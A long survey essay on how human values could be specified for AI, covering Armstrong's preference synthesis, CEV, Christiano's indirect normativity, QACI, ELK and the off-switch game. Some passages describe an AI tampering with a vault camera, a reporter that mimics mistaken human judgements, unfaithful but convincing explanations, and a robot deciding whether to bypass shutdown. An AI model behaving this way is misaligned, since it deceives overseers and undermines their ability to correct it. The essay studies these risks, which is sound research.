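Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions because they concern what should count as a preference and what as an error. They regard their result as a case of David Hume's point that facts cannot establish what ought to be without a premise about what ought to be.

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob has been betting as if he held a stronger one, and she calls. She may want the money and have calculated that she is probably ahead. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his manner that he will. If we could read the program her brain is running, we could see whether her decision depends on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to know which part of the program represents the cards, and the parts of a brain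 are not labelled.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives a case in which even the complete program is not enough to determine what a device wants. The device presses one button until an observer presses a switch, then presses a different button. The switch may have overridden what the device wanted, freed it to do what it already wanted, or changed what it enjoys. Those are very different things to do to a person, but the program is the same in all three cases.

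Yet people work out what others want every day, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. But a machine need not get these assumptions from the dieter, because a designer could have written the rule about calm statements in advance, without consulting her.

### How many assumptions would be enough

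When Armstrong presented the result on a forum, one reader thought he had overstated its importance. The reader gave the example of making a sandwich with a kitchen knife that morning. If people always did the opposite of what they wanted, the reader must have wanted to be stabbed, which is obviously false. The reader suggested that a few more obvious tests like this might leave only harmless theories of what people want.

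Armstrong replied that ruling out one reward function is easy but adds at most one bit of information, and that very many wrong reward functions are simpler than the right one. He thought people would end up writing the right one by hand to exclude enough of the wrong ones. The reader answered that each test removes many candidates at once. Armstrong asked to see the tests written out and suspected they would be trickier than they sounded. The reader sketched a scoring rule based on examples of what people do and don't do, but admitted it was unclear how to choose the examples of what they don't do.

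The reader has a point about the logic. The proof shows that a preference for simplicity is insufficient, and other assumptions may do better. But an assumption that seems obvious can still be wrong. A third participant considered the assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. If human activity is making a terrible future more likely, for reasons nobody yet understands, a machine that assumes this might conclude that people want that future.

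*reward learning summary*, another forum page, makes a similar but more precise proposal. It would score each planner by how well it does on randomly chosen reward functions and treat high-scoring planners as more probable, since evolution presumably favoured creatures that could get what they wanted. This would count against the explanations that the dieter acts by reflex or always errs. Used alone, however, it would favour the explanation that she rationally wants cake, because no planner scores higher than a perfectly rational one.

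### Armstrong's method for building a utility function

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for working out a person's preferences. According to the Future of Life Institute's introduction to an interview with him, people build in the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining preferences, and the AI does most of the work of inferring what the preferences are. The result is a utility function for one person at roughly one moment.

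Armstrong's main assumption is that preferences are found in a person's mental models of the world. He defines a partial preference as a comparison, within such a model, between two situations that differ in one respect, as when someone wishes to be rich rather than poor. Mental models are inside the head, so a machine that could identify them would not be relying on behaviour alone, and the proof would not apply to it. Armstrong acknowledged that we choose to call these features preferences and that nothing about the universe requires us to.

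The machine would estimate how the person would answer short hypothetical questions designed to disturb her existing views as little as possible. It would give each partial preference a weight, then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations and add them together. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences and uses them to raise or lower the weights of other preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes sorting the preferences by level, starting at the top, and revising the procedure after each level.

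An earlier version of the plan, *resolving human values completely and adequately*, uses the example of a person who likes bacon and wants to keep slim. Each value has a weight between 0 and 100, and one value can endorse or disown another. In a simplified version of the arithmetic, a dieter's liking for cake weighs 60, her wish to be slim weighs 50, and her belief that short-term wants should count for less weighs 20. Her liking for cake would outweigh her wish to be slim, but the belief reduces it from 60 to 40. She might still get cake on Sundays, since the machine looks for the best total and the two wants can usually be reconciled to some extent.

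The harder cases are those where a person has no view yet. Suppose someone has never thought about liposuction. A description that begins "lazy people can cheat by" would turn them against it, while one that begins "efficient people can optimise by" would win them over. *Resolving human values completely and adequately* proposes averaging over possible futures in which the person forms a view without undue influence from the AI. The result depends heavily on which futures qualify, and the post describes their definition as vitally important but unfinished. So the list of human assumptions may be short, but it includes "no undue influence", which nobody has defined precisely.

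Armstrong aimed for an adequate utility function, one good enough to avoid disaster, because he thought elegant theories of value usually leave out much of what people care about. The procedure contains many arbitrary choices, and he hoped that different choices would all lead to acceptable results. *Full toy model for preference learning* tries the procedure on a simple artificial agent with contradictory preferences, partly to find out where it works badly. In 2019 he put the chance of reaching a safe AI this way at 10 per cent or more.

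One commenter on the agenda observed that once somebody has chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" against which the machine could check its answer. Armstrong agreed and said this was one reason he spoke of synthesising a utility function rather than learning it. This changes how the circularity objection applies. If the procedure defines what the dieter prefers, it cannot get her preferences wrong, but people still need a reason to accept the definition. Armstrong answered that designers should keep some of their own judgements outside the procedure and test its output against them, rejecting, for example, a result that led to universal loneliness. These checks rely on human judgement, and they could take a single round before anyone switches the machine on, or more.

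The dieter may also reject the result because a machine produced it. Armstrong noticed that nearly everyone has some urge to answer "no" when told what they really want, and he had no settled solution. He suggested involving the person in building the function. He also suggested that the AI might subtly steer her towards accepting it, if people were confident that it was safe. But this would make her rejection, the best evidence that the AI had made a mistake, less reliable.

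### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI also starts from a few human assumptions, but these are philosophical theories about minds and morality. Ku wants to define an ethical goal precisely enough for a computer to calculate it. To separate the philosophy from the engineering, she supposes that the computer has unlimited processing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain.

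In Ku's method, the computer first looks for the decision procedure each brain is running. It chooses one that matches the brain's causal structure, compresses the person's behaviour well, and interprets the person as being as reasonable as possible, a requirement philosophers call charity. It then determines what the person's thoughts are about, starting from sensations and building up through logic and cause and effect. Finally, it finds the standards people apply when they decide what to value, and works out what those standards imply. Armstrong's method keeps a bigot's bigotry if he has no meta-preference against it, whereas Ku's would remove it if it conflicts with the standards he reasons by.

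The Armstrong and Mindermann result helps to show which of Ku's assumptions can distinguish the dieter's wants from their opposite. Good compression is a form of simplicity, which cannot do this alone, but charity can because it counts against any account in which she is always mistaken. Charity is also a normative assumption that Ku supplies.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, asked what Ku's design gained over Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal, which relies on what a person would conclude after long reflection under ideal conditions and so takes fewer positions on the nature of morality. Dai was not convinced of the positions Ku had built in. He also suggested that people's basic standards hardly determine their moral views, which depend a good deal on how they compete for status. Many people, he said, may currently be in competitions that make them want to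 freeze their views and stop reflecting, and he asked what Ku's algorithm would do with them.

Ku answered that status-seeking is one of many influences that distort people's views, and that her algorithm ignores these distortions and follows only correct reasoning from a person's own standards. She thought Christiano's proposal was more vulnerable because it simulates the whole person, including their biases. Her reply is a good one if a person's standards lead to definite conclusions. If they leave most moral questions open, as Wei Dai suspected, correct reasoning could reach many different conclusions, and the algorithm would need a further rule for choosing among them. On the worry about built-in theories, Ku hoped that people could check whether the programmed theory matched what they mean by "ought", though this check would again depend on human judgement. Ideally, she hoped, the program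 could also revise its own theory.

Another reader raised a difficulty with calling one account of a brain the best explanation. A being that could predict every particle in a woman's brain would have no use for the idea that she wants things. Even with perfect information, it would need instructions about what to look for, so the reader would want to tell it to interpret people by their own standards of what it is to have a mind.

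### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, a single-author preprint, Spizzirri (2026) argues that the whole approach is limited. The argument covers any method that represents human values as a fixed object, such as a reward function, a written constitution or a learned model of preferences, and has a system optimise for it. Spizzirri accepts that these methods can produce well-behaved systems, but denies that they can by themselves keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable, more independent and further removed from its training conditions.

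Spizzirri gives three reasons. Hume's gap means that records of what people choose cannot establish what a system ought to value. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure, so no single scale can represent them all. And a capable system changes the world in ways that change what value words mean, so any fixed statement of values goes out of date. He thinks the usual fixes undermine one another. Learning values from data works only if the data support only one answer, which plural values prevent. Weighing plural values against each other requires grounds for the weights, which data cannot provide. Both fixes also work only while the concepts keep their meaning.

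The argument from Hume's gap is the weakest argument against Armstrong. Hume's point is about conclusions drawn from facts alone, but the limited-assumptions view openly adds a premise about what ought to count. Spizzirri replies that adopting a framework, such as the assumption that people have a utility function, only moves the problem. That is true, but it moves the problem to a premise that people can read and dispute, which is where Armstrong wants it.

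Plural values are a more serious difficulty. *Resolving human values* adds weighted values together, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that values have no common measure. Spizzirri argues that meta-preferences do not solve this, because they are values too and conflict in the same way. The regress never ends unless someone stops it with an arbitrary choice. He thinks that keeping several objectives separate, as the researchers on donated livers did, only postpones the choice, because the system must still pick one of the remaining options by a hidden weighting, something like a coin toss, or asking a person every time.

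People also have to act on conflicting values, though. A parliament dividing a budget between hospitals and prisons has no common measure for health and safety, but it still has to vote. Armstrong would accept that his procedure makes similarly arbitrary choices. He bets that many different choices would be tolerable, and Spizzirri does not show that they would be disastrous. Spizzirri's argument does show that someone who uses such a procedure should not claim to have found the one correct balance.

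Spizzirri would rather have a system develop values through its interactions with others, roughly as children do. He concedes that people would still have to specify the system's design, its training environment and the criteria for success, and that checking whether the resulting values are genuine would be no easier than before. So his alternative also starts from a limited set of human assumptions, though these are about how values should form rather than which values the system should have.

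### Cases that nobody foresaw

Spizzirri's third reason bears most directly on whether a finite list is enough. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, and everyone takes that to mean it explains its reasoning clearly. The system then becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparent" can now mean either that an explanation is clear or that it is accurate, and the people who wrote the rule never chose between these meanings because they had not needed to. Spizzirri adds that collecting more ratings may not help, since raters cannot reliably tell whether an explanation is accurate.

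Armstrong had been working on the same problem, which he called concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he gave the example of an AI that learns to value pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. Later it gains the ability to change the writing, and the smiles and the word no longer always appear together. The AI should notice this and produce several interpretations of what its reward might have meant. He added that a person decides which differences matter. The pictures contain hundreds of features that could in principle vary separately, and we count two because only those two interest us.

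Some concepts have only one reasonable extension, as when a car in a new colour is still a car. Others have several, such as temperature, which once meant how hot or cold something felt and now has one successor in physics and another in the science of sensation. Moral ideas can be extended too, and Armstrong saw votes for women as a fairly direct extension of the declaration that all men are created equal. But he knew of no theory showing that such extensions must succeed or must fail, and thought the question was more a matter for experiment.

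The rule about trusting the dieter's calm statements is enough until a drug lets her eat as much cake as she likes without gaining weight. She calmly said that she wanted to diet, but she may have wanted to be slim, or to be the sort of person who can refuse cake. Before the drug, dieting served both aims, and the rule doesn't settle which one to follow now. A designer could add another rule for cases where a concept splits, such as "prefer the reading that is easier to undo". The list of rules would still be finite and give an answer, though not necessarily the answer she would have given. If the added rule is "ask her", the list is still finite, but using it requires a human in the loop.

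### Whether language models already have the assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote before large language models were in common use. The human writing these models learn from is full of people interpreting one another, in novels, advice columns, court judgments and apologies. A model shown the woman with her cake would very likely say she had a lapse, although nobody gave it a rule about calm statements. It may have absorbed the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people must have. If so, listing them may be largely unnecessary.

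This does not contradict the proof. Writing "she had a lapse" is also human behavior, and treating such sentences as evidence of what the woman wants is a normative assumption. A developer who accepts the model's interpretation as correct has made that assumption, perhaps without noticing. But this one short assumption replaces many that nobody managed to write down, which supports the view that a limited set is enough.

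But people's interpretations differ, and so presumably does the writing that records them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another experiment, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued with them. Even the order of the questions can alter what people say they value. A model trained on this writing has learned many sets of assumptions, and it will apply one of them to the dieter. The choice may depend on whose writing was most common in its training, what its developers later rewarded, or how someone worded the question.

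## The view that predicted or idealised judgement can replace the living judge

A model that has learned how people interpret one another may also be able to predict what they would say about something they have not seen. Some researchers think such a system could replace living judges. It would use the verdict people would give if asked, or an idealised verdict, which is the one they would give under better conditions, such as knowing more and having longer to think. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* uses idealisation as its example of how to specify an AI's values without stating them directly.

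### A committee that never meets

In his exchange with Bridgers, Charlie Steiner said that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal would not need to meet if the AI could predict its conclusion. He reasoned that a committee is a physical system, so an AI good at predicting physical systems can predict it. He represented the committee as a function of the time and the proposal. Before an important decision, the AI would predict what the committee would conclude and treat that as feedback on its proposal.

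This would save a lot of work. A real committee might get through five proposals in an afternoon, while the AI could predict a verdict on every important decision it makes. Steiner also thought it would be safer, because an AI can flatter or mislead real committee members but has nobody to influence when it predicts their verdict as part of its own decision-making.

Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. The obvious way to find out is to hold some of the meetings and compare the results. If the predictions proved very accurate, which is an empirical question, most of the meetings could stop, as Bridgers accepted. People would hold only enough of them to notice if the predictions began to go wrong. So Steiner's argument refutes the claim that people have to review every proposal, but not the claim that they have to review some.

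Even a perfect prediction of people's judgement can mislead, because the people may be wrong. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge its plans by what the vault's camera would show. Some plans tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it, and people who see only the picture approve these plans.

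To predict the footage, the AI must have worked out that it would be misleading. Its developers therefore train an extra part of the model, which the paper calls a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases: a "direct translator", which puts the model's information into human terms, and a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the footage would say. Their answers differ only when a plan is too clever for people to see through, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the training cases make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

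Steiner's predicted committee has the same weakness as the human simulator. He could reasonably answer that the AI should predict a committee that knows about the camera, but no such committee will meet, so there is no longer a real verdict to compare with the prediction. This answer is also a first step from prediction to idealisation, which goes much further in the four proposals that follow.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

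In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to describe what a very powerful AI should aim at if its programmers could give it any goal they could define. He began with an example in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

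Yudkowsky also considered a harder case, in which Fred has decided to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind might find that he simply hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalisation. It might also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The plan would horrify that person, so Yudkowsky did not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, though it might take a long argument to persuade the Fred of today of this.

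The proposal applies this to everyone. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The last condition is included because people develop differently among others than they would alone. People's wishes also determine which of their desires the extrapolation should count, and the procedure may rewrite itself if they would want it to.

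The AI acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust them. Spread is how unpredictable a wish is. Muddle is how self-contradictory it is, as when someone would not want a banana if given one but would complain if denied it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. A strong, clear preference in 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60 per cent.

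He also wanted the procedure to give more weight to "no" than to "yes". If people's remote future selves would care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with it now, though it may be a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes. He was already revising these rules when he published them, and came to think that some belonged to a later stage.

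The view appeals partly because people who disagree about values might still agree on the procedure. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a website about AI alignment and mathematics, compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants to program an AI with the other's figure or with one halfway between. But they might agree to program it with the rules of scientific inference and let it work out the mass.

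Someone still has to write the first version of the procedure, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that even handing decisions to humanity is a decision. He called this first version an initial dynamic, and its main purpose is to find out what procedure people would prefer instead. Programmers don't have to get it exactly right, because it can correct their mistakes, but it has to work well enough to answer very hard questions. Different acceptable starting points might also lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. Yudkowsky was willing to accept this as long as the result was a good place to live.

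### Whose wishes count, and who checks

People also choose whose wishes to extrapolate. The version on Arbital includes everyone now alive, even young children, but leaves out animals and the dead. The reasons are partly political, since living people can object if a project ignores them, and the boundary is also simple. If animals or the dead ought to count, they can be included later through the extrapolated wishes of the living.

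A commenter on the page found the boundary less natural. A rich person might want people to be weighted by their present influence, a traditionalist might want to include everyone who ever lived, and a mother of many children might want to include the people who would have lived in the future. Each has an argument for their choice. The commenter added that equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who would have to cooperate, which seems a poor way to avoid conflict.

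A worse possibility is that most people's extrapolated wishes turn out to be selfish. Yudkowsky conceded that a majority might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. Arbital describes a safeguard in which the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project would get a single yes-or-no vote on the result. If the vote was no, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power to. This is a sensible precaution, but it is also a human judgement about which wishes should count, which the designers have to make beforehand.

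Yudkowsky also considered putting a living judge at the end of the procedure. The programmers would appoint one tolerant and broad-minded person, the Last Judge, to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The judge could catch a fault in the procedure, but good futures can look bad to people who come before them. He thought that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of America in 2000, and might have wondered whether abolition was such a good idea.

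On Arbital, the judge may sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the future they rejected. This is meant to stop them from trying different futures until they find one they like. Yudkowsky would have allowed them about three attempts for the same reason. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them four.

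A single yes or no may be a weak check. Yudkowsky gave the example of infants, whose own extrapolated wishes might lead them to become something other than human adults. A Last Judge might have to decide whether to allow such a future after seeing the weeping parents and reading a wise-sounding justification. Yudkowsky doubted that he could answer ten such questions without a mistake. He was also unsure whether a Last Judge would be necessary, and left that question to a future theory of safe AI. His proposal removes nearly all consultation with people, but he did not claim to have shown that this final check could also be removed.

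### A simulated person with time to think

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) makes the judge one person instead of everyone, which allows it to define the goal much more precisely. Somebody first makes a mathematical model of a particular human brain, then specifies a simulated environment in which that person has powerful computers and centuries to think. Whatever values the person eventually decides on become the AI's goal.

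Nobody could carry out the whole calculation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the proposal to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. This definition is precise, although nobody could count the primes. Mathematicians can still estimate n quite closely, and supporters of the proposal hope an AI could likewise estimate what the person would decide.

In *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, Christiano explained how an AI could use such an estimate. He defined U(w) as how good he would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI does not know U, but it can choose the action for which its estimate of U is highest, allowing for its uncertainty. It does not need to simulate centuries of philosophy to guess that this reflection would not lead him to favour killing everyone. He also considered a function that scores actions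 instead of worlds. He thought the reflection for this function need only make the person as wise as the AI. If an action has a good consequence that the AI cannot foresee, the person's approval of that consequence could not guide the AI anyway.

Christiano proposed this because people trying to avert a catastrophe may not have time to settle what is good, and could leave that question to someone with more time. He thought, probably fairly, that it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

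One reader objected that if the AI's goal depends on what a hypothetical person says, the AI might look for a way to make the person say something easy to achieve. Another answered that the AI has no such control if the process doesn't depend on what the AI does. That seems right, but a person who spends centuries thinking about AI may well try to predict what this one will do. It is also hard to define what it would mean to be nearly right about a person's eventual philosophy, whereas an estimate of a number can be off by a known percentage.

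The designers of such a system choose the brain and everything about its surroundings, including whether the simulated person has anyone to argue with. The simulated person decides when to stop. The result depends heavily on whether that person is still a good judge of human affairs by then. Christiano himself later worried that hypothetical people so unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions, or at least different conclusions from ours.

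### Delegating to later selves

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a second definition of the goal, which doesn't require simulating centuries of deliberation. A person today delegates the judgement to their later self in some possible future, who delegates it to a still later self, and so on. The woman who inherited her father's letters might delegate the decision to herself next year, provided that she has had a safe and peaceful year. The last self in the chain says what they want. Meanwhile, the AI protects all these selves so that they can think undisturbed.

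In a discussion of the report, Christiano gave two reasons for preferring this to his 2012 proposal. The people in the chain are much like people who will actually exist, so their judgement should be less strange. The AI also needs only fairly simple predictions about such people and the future, which a system able to gain power would have to make anyway.

A commenter doubted that the AI could make all the predictions in the chain. The chain might lead to a person in a future that the AI thinks very unlikely, and the AI has no practical need to be good at predicting such futures. The commenter also wondered how anyone would get an opinion out of the last person, who would be thinking about their own life. You could copy that person into a simulation and explain the situation, but then the copy would know that it was not living in the real world.

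Christiano would have preferred to ask each person only about their own future, much as people tell their AI what to do next, but he saw a difficulty. If the AI has done badly and can no longer get people what they want, it should conclude that it ought to have acted differently and aim for another future. Someone in the bad future who realises this has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the woman's assistant gave her poor advice when she was thirty, and because of it she moved to Leeds, where she met her husband and had two children. At fifty she can see that the advice was poor, but if she says so, the AI will steer towards a life in which the children are never born. Christiano wrote that it was not really clear how to handle this.

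Somebody again has to choose the person at the start of the chain and the questions put to each self. The chain's advantage over the simulated centuries is that nobody has to list the ideal conditions in advance, because each self picks the next. But every self then has to choose well, and a long series of small steps may end with someone the first person would never have chosen.

### One day and a random file

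In Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval, the AI does consult a living person, but its "question" is a large file of random text, which it generates and sends to the user's computer. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back a file, the "answer". Until the answer arrives, the AI does nothing else. It then starts to work towards a goal that depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been different.

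For example, the AI may consider what the user would have written if the file had asked for a formula representing human values. Nobody expects a good formula after one day, so the AI considers a second version of the same day, in which the file contains the first answer and a request to improve it, then a third, and so on. The chain ends when an answer begins with an agreed phrase marking it as finished, followed by the formula.

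It is not obvious how a computer could make sense of "the same day with a different question". *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* defines a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else, so that one question can be replaced with another. The same split would nearly always produce garbage when applied to other possible worlds, but the hope is that it works often enough for the useful cases to outweigh the noise. Leake and Persson later gave a full mathematical version in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, which they believed filled in most of the critical details.

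The user's day is over before the AI starts to pursue its goal, so the AI cannot change what the user thinks. This fixes the user's values, which Leake regarded as an advantage, but anyone who expects values to keep changing will see it as a fault.

The design also limits how strange the judge can become. Every hypothetical user wakes up on the same morning with the same memories, and knows about the earlier ones only from the file. A chain of a thousand days is therefore more like a thousand colleagues leaving notes for one another than one person thinking for three years. This prevents any user from turning into the remote being that worried Christiano, but it also prevents them from learning anything that takes more than a day to understand.

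Here the designers choose the user, the length of the interval and the first real question, while the hypothetical user decides when to write the closing phrase. Leake suggested variations, such as longer intervals, many users who can talk to one another, or access to a very powerful calculator. Any of these might improve the answer, but somebody has to decide which of them do.

### What makes conditions ideal

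All four proposals assume that some conditions for judging are better than others. If "ideal conditions" means whatever conditions lead people to the right answer, the definition is circular, because the right answer is itself defined as what people would say under ideal conditions. An AI can't calculate anything from that.

If someone tells you to define the nonsense word "flongy" however a flongier version of yourself would, Yudkowsky argued, you have nothing to start from. A version of yourself with more knowledge and quicker thinking is easier to pin down, and its idea of wisdom could be the starting point for another round of idealisation. Starting from a list of conditions like these avoids the emptiness, but someone then has to judge the list, and Arbital concedes that even terms such as "know more" seem complicated and value-laden.

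In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing a thing he meant wanting to want it, and conditions are ideal when we have imagined the thing as fully as possible. To find out whether a life at sea is worth wanting, you would imagine it as fully as you could, including the discomforts, and see whether you wanted to want it.

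This condition is definite, so the theory has content. But it is fair to ask why imagination should have such authority, since someone who pictures an operation in full detail may stop wanting it even when having it would be wise.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why a theory of value should appeal to people's responses under ideal conditions rather than their actual responses. We normally prefer some conditions for judging because they make a judge more likely to be right. If you want to know the time, for example, you trust someone with a reliable watch over someone who is guessing. That works because the time does not depend on what anyone thinks it is. But if things are valuable because of how people respond to them, there is no independent fact for a better-placed judge to track, and the ordinary reason for idealising is gone. A theorist could say that idealisation avoids absurd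 results, but that corrects the theory by a standard from outside it.

An AI designer can avoid Enoch's objection by claiming only that informed people are more likely than uninformed ones to be right about value, not that idealised judgement makes things valuable. But this assumes a standard of value apart from what people say and approve of when they think it over. Making this assumption means rejecting the second step of the circularity objection, and the designer would then have to explain what the standard is.

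The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was drawn to the idealising view and then troubled by it, considered the possible ways of choosing the idealising conditions. The designer could look for conditions that are right for everyone, whatever they want. Full information is the best candidate. In Carlsmith's example, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but does not know that it is a simple robot without consciousness. Once he knows, he has no reason to take it to the park.

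A being with full information, however, would not be much like Alfred. Carlsmith imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the universe with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, in the service of ideas that no human could grasp, and it tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith could not tell whether it had seen something precious or had just become an alien. Nor would the extra information settle what to do when two of his wishes conflict, or what to want for its own sake if the facts he already has don't settle that.

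The conditions could instead be the ones the person now thinks ideal. But people are often undecided about this too, just as a group that disagrees about which voting system is best can't settle the question by using the best one. The person's present view may also be mistaken. At the age of twenty, someone might endorse a way of reflecting that shuts out new information, and most of us would want to save them from it.

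It is circular to define ideal conditions as those people would choose if they were already in ideal conditions. It does not help much if people approve of the procedure after going through it, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paper clips could be grateful for the brainwashing.

Adding more checks does not provide a natural stopping point either. Carlsmith imagined ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of their own. He then asked why it should not be a hundred copies or a billion years, and compared the exercise to a game of naming the largest number.

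### When the answers differ

The choice of conditions matters more if different reasonable lists lead to different answers, and Carlsmith gave reasons to think they might. A person's values can depend on the order in which they meet people, books and experiences, as the woman's wishes depended on which of her father's letters she opened first. This could be true even of someone who eventually read everything.

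He imagined a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. His idealised self would value mainly his own good if he read the novel, but would otherwise go on caring about others. After reading it, he would think the novel had helped him see the truth, but he would think the same if it had brainwashed him. Until someone decides whether the idealisation procedure includes reading the novel, there is no single answer to what he would want under ideal conditions.

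The answers may still overlap. Carlsmith thought that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to spend everything on eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they disagreed about other things. In a similar example on Arbital, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paper clips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. An AI should prevent people from being turned into paper clips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

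The overlap is most useful for ruling out disasters. It helps much less with questions on which thoughtful people differ, such as how to treat animals or how far parents may shape their children, because the result is likely to depend on who wrote the list. A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that betting on overlap is not equally rational for everyone. People who are unsure of their values have little to lose by deferring to a long reflection, while someone with firm convictions could lose what they care about most.

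Carlsmith concluded that a person's idealised selves are better thought of as advisers. Even if every procedure led to the same self, the person could refuse to follow it. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might be a Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject that self. This is close to Ruth Chang's view that people partly make their values by choosing, and Carlsmith credited her with some of the inspiration. A living person would still decide whose advice to take, but they could decide that once and delegate the rest.

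### Referring to a judgement without asking for it

The best defence of these proposals is that a definition can refer to human judgement without anyone consulting a human. The phrase "the letters she would keep if she read them all" does this. Likewise, the phrase "what this user would have written on that day if the file had contained this question" can describe one answer even if nobody asks the user.

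This answers the complaint that the definition of the target is circular, as long as the proposals identify the judge by something other than giving the right answers, such as a particular brain, a particular day or knowledge of particular facts. People have to choose the description and may choose badly, as the novel shows, but a bad choice doesn't by itself make the definition circular. They can also choose once, so the definition doesn't require them to be available later.

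The complaint about checking still stands, because a definition determines which answer is correct without giving anyone a reason to think that the AI has found it. Mathematicians can test a formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number by counting the primes below small numbers. The nearest equivalent for human judgement would be to test the AI on small idealisations. Researchers could have it predict what Fred will choose once he learns where the diamond is, then tell him and see. Success in thousands of cases like this would be some evidence about harder ones. But nobody can ask Fred what he thinks after three hundred years of reflection, and success with the boxes is little evidence that the AI can predict that. Idealising the judge is meant to avoid the mistakes of a real committee, but the more a design does this, the less there is to compare the prediction with.

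The proposals offer some protection against a system influencing the judge it consults. An AI cannot flatter a person who exists only in a definition, or change what someone thought in the past. It could still influence the people who choose the definition, if it already exists when they choose it.

To predict accurately what someone would decide, an AI might have to simulate them in such detail that the simulation was conscious. If so, these proposals would still require the AI to consult somebody. Leake hoped that a properly aligned AI would take account of any harm to such a simulation. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to avoid creating one at all, and acknowledged that this might limit how accurately it could predict individuals.

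## The view that the specification need never be finished

An assistant could also sort the letters without a final account of what the woman wants. It would keep a working estimate, act on it where that seemed safe, and let her correct it until all the letters were sorted. People who favour this approach accept the circle described in the circularity objection. If only human judgement can show that a specification is right, they would rather keep a person available to judge than rely on a list of assumptions or a definition of an ideal judge.

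In the simpler version of this view, the machine is uncertain about the person's goal and learns about it by watching and asking. A more ambitious version also lets people correct how the machine learns, how it interprets their corrections, and how it learns to interpret them.

### Assistance games and the off switch

Designers usually give a machine a reward function that it treats as correct. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows a crucial part of it, usually written θ. For the letter-sorting assistant, θ might be the list of letters the woman would want to keep. The assistant starts by assigning a probability to each possible list and updates these probabilities as it sees what she does.

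The machine's reward depends on the true list, whatever she says about its work. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this removes a fault of training on human ratings, where a system can gain by fooling the raters. The machine also has a reason to ask questions, because it earns more reward when it knows more about θ.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

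Suppose the person always decides correctly, allowing the action when U is positive and stopping it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot gets to take every good action and avoids every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is the smaller of these two quantities:

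E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0)  and  E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)

The first is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without permission.

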